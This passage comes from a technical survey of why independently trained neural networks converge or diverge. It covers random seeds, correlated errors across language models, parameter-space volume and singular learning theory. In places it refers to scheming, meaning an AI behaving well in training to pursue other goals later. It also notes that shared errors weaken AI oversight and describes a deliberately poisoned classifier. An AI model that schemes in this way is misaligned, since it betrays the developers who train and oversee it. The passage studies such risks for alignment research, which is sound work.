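| Number of neurons | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties for sparse or simple weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. Harder tasks require more of it, so the weights move further from their starting points, and the weights of different networks end up further apart. But fewer ways of computing the answer work on harder tasks, so the networks' dynamics become more alike. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to whether networks behave differently.

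Similar dynamics did not reliably predict similar behaviour either. Stronger feature learning made the copies' dynamics on the training task more alike but their behaviour on longer trials more varied, possibly because the copies overfitted. The researchers found the encouraging effect of size while holding feature learning constant as they widened the networks, and they warn that with ordinary settings, widening can make the dynamics less alike. The behaviour measure compares only losses, so two networks that make different mistakes of equal size count as identical.

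### Language models trained from different seeds

The best evidence on how random seeds affect language models comes from Pythia, a family of open models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, using nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way for most seeds, with a few outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared what five copies at each size predict for the next token. If $p$ and $p'$ are two copies' probabilities for the next token $s$ in a given context, the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

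$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_s p(s) \log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. The copies grew alike between steps 16 and 256, as each learned how common every token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though every copy's loss was falling. After that, the larger models slowly grew alike again, while the smallest hardly did.

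The average hides that, by the end of training, the copies agreed well on common tokens but were further apart on rare ones than before training began. Rare tokens, like hazard frames in driving data, contribute little to the average loss, so minimizing it does little to make the copies agree on them.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which models of the same size either mostly succeed or mostly fail, depending on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced the jump from failure to success in Pythia models to the moment when a model learns the attention pattern a task needs, and noted that larger models are more likely to succeed. Larger models therefore seem to differ less between seeds, at least on common text and in abilities that they nearly always acquire. But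 410 million parameters is far below the size of current commercial models, and these studies provide little evidence about unusual inputs.

### Do stronger models converge?

Training a frontier model many times just to compare the copies would be extremely expensive, so most of the evidence on larger models comes from comparing models from different developers.

If independently trained copies of a network converged on the same behaviour, engineers could learn a lot about the next copy by testing one. If 100 such copies all behave alike on a stress test, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of further copies would behave differently, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The shared behaviour could still be wrong. All 60 of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks with weight decay learned Equal-Count, which is the wrong rule for anyone who wanted Nested.

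In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks grow, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute internally for each input) converge on a common statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence came from how researchers measured similarity. Some measures compare the overall geometry of two representations. The score that unrelated networks get by chance on these measures grows roughly like $d/n$, where $d$ is the width of the representation and $n$ the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike even when they are unrelated. Other measures count how many of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. The overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs,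 whatever the width.

Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the pairing of inputs, and corrected for it. Most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained, even between image and language models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction can remove a real trend when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

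Networks with similar representations can still give different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found their representations most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights scored as more similar than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture.

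Errors are more relevant to safety. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar errors, across 130 models.

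These figures probably overstate how much the models share. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more than a third of the time. Answer keys also contain mistakes. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' networks got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples wrong, and some of those examples arguably have the wrong label. As models improve, mistakes in the key probably account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong, which would make strong models look more alike.

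Shared errors still cause practical problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in a test of Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models had the right answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

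$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are independent and 8.8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. In a test of 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. The test included a true opposite for each false claim, so this percentage should be lower where false claims are rarer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

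Gorbett and colleagues can detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, both have made a mistake. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so nobody can detect the error from the answers alone.

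## Why training reaches some solutions far more often than others

All 60 one-layer bracket networks with weight decay learned Equal-Count, although an enormous number of other functions fit their training data equally well. This tendency is called inductive bias. It may come from the architecture, if most of the parameter settings that fit the data compute similar functions. It may also come from the training method, if that method tends to reach unusual settings. What someone would have to change to get a different solution depends on which of these is the cause.

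### Random parameters usually give simple functions

An architecture maps each parameter setting to one function. Some functions correspond to a much larger share of the settings than others.

Even in a single neuron, random parameter settings produce some functions far more often than others. Take a neuron that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to the four possible input pairs, so an even split would give each function 6.25% of the settings. When $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are random numbers between −1 and 1, "always 0" and "always 1" get about 27% each. "1 only if both inputs are 1" gets about 2%, and "1 if exactly one input is 1" gets none, because a single neuron cannot compute it.

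Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the same thing in a network with seven on-off inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The network has 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128} \approx 3 \times 10^{38}$ of them. They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about

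$$P(r) = \frac{1}{128 \ln 2 \times r} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

The most common function therefore appears about 1% of the time. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The formula implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion samples can cover only about ten of those, so the formula is extrapolated over the rest.

The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression method could describe their 128 outputs briefly. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate this to a general bound from algorithmic information theory,

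$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of the function, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. The bound does not prove that a network is biased towards simple functions. It limits what the bias can look like if there is one, and the evidence that there is one comes from the sampling. Both the bound and the sampling suggest that the probabilities barely depend on the number of parameters, once the network is large enough to express nearly every function. Adding parameters creates a huge number of new settings, but simple functions keep their share.

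A correlation between simplicity and success could still have some other cause, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions. In tanh networks, random weights with a larger spread produce complex functions more often. They trained networks with a small and a large spread on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, networks with the small spread, which have the stronger bias, did much better than those with the large spread.

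Even the weaker bias was large by ordinary standards, since the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. It was not enough because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. With the stronger bias, the two effects roughly cancel:

$$2^{K}\ \text{functions} \times 2^{-K}\ \text{probability each} = 1.$$

The total probability is then about the same at every level of complexity. If the probability per function falls more slowly than this, complex functions are more likely in total because there are so many more of them.

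A bias towards simplicity helps only if the right answer is simple. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. For the strongly biased networks, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. A driving network with the same tendency might learn a rule that leaves out an exception people care about. The free-energy formula describes when a simpler solution is favoured in this way.

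### Guess and check

Training without gradients is one way to separate the architecture's effect on which solution is found from the training method's effect. One such method, guess and check, draws random parameter settings until one fits the training data, then keeps it.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why guess and check, which tries random parameter settings until one fits the training data, can work in a network with far more parameters than examples. Let $p$ be the probability that a random setting computes the target function. The search takes at most $1/p$ tries on average, because the target fits the data and finding any other function that fits only ends the search sooner. Guess and check therefore behaves much like a learner choosing from a list of about $1/p$ functions.

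For such a list there is a standard calculation. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs gets all of $n$ random examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that any bad function among $N$ candidates passes is therefore at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a small $\delta$, with $N \approx 1/p$, gives

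$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If one in a million random parameter settings computes the target, then with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 1.7%. A search that takes three times as long as average raises this bound by 0.1 percentage points.

This formula does not include the number of parameters or the number of functions that fit the data. A simple target has a relatively large $p$, so learning it takes few examples, no matter how many bad functions also fit. Counting arguments about scheming (an AI system behaving well in training to pursue other goals later) also depend on whether one counts solutions or weights them by volume.

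In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume of parameter space than those that don't. If so, any reasonable search would usually end at a good solution, and the main advantage of gradient descent would be speed. The rival view is that most settings that fit the data generalise badly, and gradient descent succeeds because it finds the unusual ones that generalise well.

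### Experiments that disagree

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on very small image tasks and found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this match to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 handwritten digits as 0 or 7. When the weights started anywhere between −1 and 1, as in the 2022 experiment, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches) averaged 83.6% on new digits and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%.

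Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. The slope of the loss is then tiny, and training nearly stops. Guess and check does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change which digit gets the higher score.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already made no training errors, but further training improved nearly all of them on new digits, so on this task the best solutions occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but barely changed those of guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check's results worse, while SGD's either got worse or stayed the same.

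These experiments could not use much data, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. Coin flips match 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in about 4 billion.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit with a method from molecular simulation. For four tasks, the paper estimated how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Among networks with low training loss, the most common test performance was generally as good as that of SGD-trained networks or better. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

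Yang and colleagues had used more data than Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues suspected that this explained the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so a network with $N$ weights has exactly $2^N$ settings. The number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$ is the density of states, $g(A, Q)$. Nobody can list all the settings, but the Wang–Landau algorithm can estimate $g$ by a random walk. At each step it flips a few weights and accepts the change with probability

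$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the accuracies after the flip. Moves to rarer combinations always go ahead, while moves to more common ones often do not. After each step the algorithm raises its estimate of $g$ for the current combination, which makes a return less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly right, and the algorithm repeats the process with smaller corrections. The longest run took 645 hours.

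Among settings with no training errors, $g$ has a sharp peak at one test accuracy. Guess and check would almost certainly end up near that accuracy if anyone could run it for long enough. For the base model, the results were:

| Training images | Digits (MNIST), random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
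| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead on digits fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points as the amount of data grew. The gap also shrank in most other comparisons, but for a deeper network on digits it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data accumulate.

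This is only a partial reconciliation. If we compare errors instead of accuracy, random sampling falls further behind gradient descent on digits, from 1.7 times as many errors at 30 images to 2.2 times at 600. On clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent still led in every comparison at 600 images, so the experiments did not reach the match between typical and trained networks that Yang and colleagues reported. Pakman and colleagues' networks also had binary weights, unlike networks in practical use, and far fewer parameters (between 75,958 and 151,862).

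### What theorems say about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that they need it in some cases but not in others. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. The network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function such as tanh between them.

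Widening this network makes guess and check worse, until it does no better than one random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent provably does well in some of the same cases, so good results there depend on using it. In linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, adding layers instead improves guess and check until it is perfect.

A rough explanation is that each entry of a wide product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries become nearly independent and measuring some gives little information about the rest. In contrast, a product of many random matrices is close to low rank before it is fitted to any data.

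Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more encouraging result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can compute the right answers. An engineer who does not know this uses a larger one of width $W$ and depth $D$, and draws its parameters uniformly from all the settings that fit $n$ examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which its output is off by more than a chosen tolerance is at most about

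$$\frac{wd\,WD}{n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof works by comparing volumes. A large network can contain the small one while its other neurons have almost no effect on the output, so the weights of those neurons are largely free. One small solution therefore accounts for a large volume of big ones.

For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, much smaller than the large network's roughly 9 million parameters. But the numerator grows with $W$, so for a fixed amount of data the bound becomes vacuous in very wide networks, which makes it compatible with Alexander and colleagues' result on width. The bound also weakens to about $W\varepsilon$, even in the favourable case, if a constant fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. At a width of 1,000, it is then vacuous unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

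### Measuring the volume around one network

Random sampling is infeasible for a language model, and so far estimating the density of states is too. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead measures the region around a single trained network. The region's local volume is the probability that random starting weights would land in it. A setting of the weights belongs to the region if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the trained network's, averaged over a sample of text, is below 0.01 nats and stays below that all along the straight line between the two.

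To estimate the volume, they pick random directions from the trained weights and find the distance $r$ at which the divergence reaches the limit. If all settings counted equally, the volume in $n$ dimensions would be

$$V = c_n\,\mathbb{E}[r^n],$$

where $c_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In practice they weight settings by their probability under the starting distribution, because some regions are otherwise infinitely large.

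The volume is hard to estimate because $r$ is raised to the power $n$. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which $r$ is 1% longer contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much volume. Almost all the volume therefore comes from a few long directions, which random sampling nearly always misses. Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often, using curvature information that the optimiser Adam already stores, and then correct for the uneven sampling. This raises the estimate considerably, but they do not know how close it is to the true volume.

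The estimated probability of getting the language model Pythia 31M by choosing parameters at random is one in $10^{3.6 \times 10^8}$, a number with 360 million zeros, so nobody will ever find this network by guess and check. The exponent is so large mainly because the model has so many parameters. Independent chances of about one in 400 billion for each parameter would give the same total.

The figure is useful mostly for comparing one network with another. It does not mean that training found the solution by luck, since training follows the slope of the loss rather than picking parameters at random. It is also not the probability of the network's behaviour, because other regions of parameter space may compute the same function. Reordering the neurons gives many such regions, but even a factor of $10^{13{,}020}$ hardly changes an exponent of 360 million.

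The most informative comparison uses networks deliberately trained to generalise badly. W. R. Huang and others built such networks in 2020 by adding a term to the loss that encourages mistakes on an extra set of images. Scherlis and Belrose did the same with an image classifier of 3.4 million parameters. This "poisoned" network still reached a low loss on its ordinary training images but did worse on new ones, and by the end of training its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network. It was smaller even when they measured the volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behave alike.

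For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume dropped below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its loss on the poison set diverged from its loss on other unseen images.

This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it is weak evidence about the failures that worry safety researchers, because the poisoned network had to learn something extra to fail. A driving network that ignores pedestrians in fog may have less to learn than one that brakes for them. If so, the bad solution could have the larger volume.

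### Does training sample by volume?

Volumes predict the outcome of training only if training reaches solutions roughly in proportion to them. In Bayesian terms, the probability $P(f)$ that random weights compute a function is a prior. After training data $S$, every function that fits has the probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison, by an overlapping group, which found that SGD reaches functions with approximately these probabilities on many datasets and architectures. Peleg and Hein object that the comparison relied on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

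Scherlis and Belrose think the exact claim is probably false for real networks. Near a minimum, gradient descent running for a time $t$ shrinks the distance to it by a factor $e^{-ht}$ in a direction with curvature $h$, whereas Bayesian sampling would leave a spread roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 4, Bayesian sampling leaves half as much spread in the second as in the first, but gradient descent at $t = 2$ leaves 0.25% as much. They think it more realistic that training ends in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the region's volume, however it behaves inside the region.

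### What the optimiser adds

The optimiser's effect is easy to calculate for the two-parameter model that must satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. Its only training input is $(1, 2)$, so each gradient descent step changes $w_2$ by twice as much as $w_1$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, gradient descent moves along the line $w_2 = 2w_1$ and stops at $(0.2, 0.4)$, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Starting from $(1, 1)$, it stops at $(0.6, 0.2)$.

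Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent slopes, so both parameters move by the same amount. Starting from $(0, 0)$, it reaches $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. The loss is zero in all three cases, but on the new input $(1, 0)$ the predictions are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.33. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the term implicit bias for this kind of preference, which training has even though the loss doesn't include it.

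The best-known example concerns classification. Suppose a straight boundary can separate two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. The usual loss then never reaches zero, and the weights keep growing. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that their direction approaches the one that solves

$$\max_w\ \min_i\ \frac{y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

This is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. Training reaches it because an example with score $s$ affects the weights in proportion to about $e^{-s}$. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the effect of one with a score of 20, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine its direction.

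A large margin makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, but maximizing the margin can also make the classifier rely on the wrong feature. Suppose a cow detector has two inputs. The first is $+1$ if the animal is shaped like a cow and $-1$ if not, and the second is $+3$ if the background is grass and $-3$ if it is sand. If the two inputs always have the same sign in the training data, the maximum-margin weights are proportional to $(1, 3)$. A cow on sand then scores $1 - 9 = -8$, so the detector misses it.

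The theorem covers linear classifiers, and the evidence for real networks is experimental. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks trained by SGD had clearly larger margins and better accuracy, while the margins of guess-and-check networks grew only slightly with width.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose optimisers for the solutions they produce as well as for their speed. In one example, small networks learned three versions of a digit-recognition task one after another, each with the pixels in a different order. Starting from identical weights, networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions and had lower-dimensional internal representations than those trained with SGD or AdamW. Unlike SGD and AdamW, Shampoo takes into account how changing one weight alters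 the slope of the loss with respect to another.

Pascanu and colleagues also propose scaling each weight's step by a power of its current size. Small weights then hardly move, and training tends to leave many weights close to zero, where engineers can remove them with little effect on the network's performance. They describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to new methods, and acknowledge that a change to the architecture might have the same effect.

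The optimiser's bias can hurt generalisation. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* studies networks that memorise their training data long before they generalise. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass, and finds that such training can trap these networks in solutions that do not generalise. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that networks trained with Adam and similar optimisers sometimes generalise worse than those trained with SGD because these optimisers partly undo the uneven mapping from parameters to functions that gives simple functions their large volume.

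Ordinary settings such as batch size also affect which solution training finds. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared small and large batches. Large batches led to solutions where the loss curved 11.8 times as sharply in its most sharply curved direction, and generalisation differed by 1.61 percentage points.

Some of these differences do not show up in test scores. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some sampled from high-volume regions and others trained with AdamW. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, and the AdamW networks about 75%. The sampled networks, which forgot less, had weight matrices that used more of their dimensions, whereas Pascanu and colleagues associated less forgetting with representations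 that use fewer dimensions. It is therefore unclear which internal properties of a network predict how well it will withstand further training.

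## When a simpler solution beats the intended one

Most of the solutions compared so far fit the training data equally well. Even if better data give the intended solution a lower loss than any rival, a learner can be far more likely to end up with a simpler solution that fits slightly worse when data are limited. This result comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which every parameter setting has a probability that changes as data arrive, and it is still unclear how far it applies to gradient descent.

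### How much room a solution has

The theory measures a solution's simplicity by the volume of nearby parameter settings with nearly as low a loss. For a solution $w^*$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks much faster for some solutions than for others.

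Take two losses whose parameters $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1. The loss $a^2+b^2$ is a round bowl with its lowest point at $(0,0)$. The settings with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$, with area $\pi\varepsilon$. The loss $a^2b^2$, an example from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, is zero whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero, so its lowest points form a cross. The settings within $\varepsilon$ of zero form a band around the cross with area

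$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

| Tolerance | Area for $a^2+b^2$ | Area for $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller divides the bowl's area by 100, but the band's area by only about 6 or 7. For a wide class of smooth losses, the volume follows

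$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$, the multiplicity, matters less. The bowl has $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. The cross has $\lambda = \tfrac12$ everywhere, with $m = 2$ at the centre and $m = 1$ along the arms. Each halving of the tolerance divides the volume by roughly $2^\lambda$, so a lower $\lambda$ means more room, and this is what the theory means by a simpler solution.

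In a regular model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, $d$. A model is regular if different settings give different functions and the loss curves upward in every direction from its lowest point. The settings within tolerance then form an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$.

Networks have a lower coefficient because in some directions their loss rises more slowly, or not at all. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance adds ¼ to the coefficient, as Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. A direction that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing. The seven-parameter ReLU network discussed earlier can be rescaled in two ways without changing its function, so on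 sufficiently varied data its coefficient is 5/2 instead of 7/2. The coefficient depends on the data as well as on the parameters. On the network's three training inputs alone, only three directions affect the loss, so the coefficient is 3/2.

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves that for networks whose nonlinear function is a polynomial, $\lambda$ at suitable solutions is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive a formula for $\lambda$ in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. With four inputs and two outputs, $\lambda$ for a typical solution rises with width until it reaches 10 at four neurons, then stays there. At 100 neurons the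 network has 600 parameters, so $\lambda$ is far below 300, half the number of parameters. For most other networks, mathematicians have only numerical estimates or bounds, such as those in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

### Free energy

After $n$ examples, Bayesian learning gives each setting $w$ a probability proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}$. Here $\varphi(w)$ is its probability before any data, and $L(w)$ is its average loss per example, which has to be of the form $-\log p$, like the loss in the driving example. The probability of a region $U$ around a solution is therefore proportional to

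$$Z(U) = \int_U e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Settings whose loss exceeds the lowest loss in the region by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, because the exponential is tiny there. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the volume of settings within a tolerance of $1/n$, and that volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy of the region:

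$$F(U) = -\log Z(U) \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda\log n.$$

Lower free energy means higher probability. The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalizes complexity, adding about $\tfrac12\log n$ for each parameter that the data determine, and grows much more slowly. Watanabe proved the full version, which adds a term $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows.

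Real networks do not always meet the proof's conditions. Levine's statement of the theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, and that the loss is real-analytic, which is stronger than smooth. A ReLU network is not even smooth, because its functions have corners. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the formula to agents that learn from rewards. They point out that when a solution's loss is above the best possible, the formula needs an extra condition on how much the solution's measured loss varies from sample to sample, which has to be checked case by case. An unintended solution that fits slightly worse than the best one needs this check.

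### The crossover

Let $u$ be a simple, unintended solution and $v$ the intended one, which fits better but is more complex. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log odds that Bayesian learning ends up near $u$ instead of $v$:

$$\log\frac{p(u)}{p(v)} \approx (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n - n\,(L_u - L_v).$$

Suppose $u$ has a loss higher by 0.001 and a coefficient lower by 50, which is what 100 fewer pinned-down parameters would give.

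| Examples | Advantage of simplicity ($50\ln n$) | Cost of the worse fit ($0.001n$) | Log odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 10 | +451 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 100 | +476 |
| 640,000 | 668 | 640 | +28 |
| 700,000 | 673 | 700 | −27 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,000 | −309 |

The two sides are equal when $n/\ln n = 50/0.001 = 50{,}000$, which gives about 670,000 examples. Up to that point the simple solution is more probable, even though it already fits the data worse. The change is abrupt because the two sides are logarithms, so a small relative difference between them is a large ratio of probabilities. At 640,000 examples the simple solution is about two trillion times as likely as the intended one, and at 700,000 the intended one is more than 500 billion times as likely as the simple one.

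The same calculation applies to the driving network that assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare obstacle. That mistake adds only 0.00007 to the average loss. If handling hazards properly raises the coefficient by 50, the network that mishandles them stays more probable until there are about 12 million training frames. The real number would be higher because successive frames of a video are nearly identical. The rarer a situation is, the more data it takes to outweigh the simpler solution.

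### Why a perfect specification may not be enough

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to argue that "perfect specification is not enough". Even if the unique minimum of the loss is exactly the behaviour people want, training could still produce the simpler solution, at least for a while. This would be a failure of deviation, because the specification demand is fully met.

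They expect this to matter for human values because values involve many special rules, edge cases and fine distinctions, and a network needs extra complexity to represent each one. A rough rule that gives the right answer on most training examples can be much simpler. They add that engineers often compress networks after training by removing weights or storing them less precisely, which also tends to trade some performance for lower complexity.

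The argument shows that such a failure is possible. Showing that it is likely would require knowing the differences in loss and coefficient between an aligned and a misaligned version of a real model, and the 0.001 and 50 above are invented. The aligned solution also need not be the more complex one. The image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose trained to do badly on new images had a smaller volume around it than the normal one. In CoinRun, though, "go right" does look simpler than "find the coin and go to it".

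More data is also a remedy, because under the formula the better fit always wins once there is enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept this, and write that for large $n$ people get what they asked for. But it is hard to know whether $n$ is large enough, because that depends on two differences between the solutions that nobody can measure without already having both.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

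Gradient descent does not draw parameter settings from a probability distribution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that training for $t$ steps still favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning with $n$ examples, where $n$ increases with $t$. If so, a network would pass through simple solutions that fit badly before it reached complex, accurate ones.

Elliott and colleagues tested a version of this prediction. Their agent tries to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid by the shortest route. In one set of training runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. Because the environment has only 14,520 possible states, they could calculate exactly the agent's regret, which is the reward it misses compared with the best possible behaviour.

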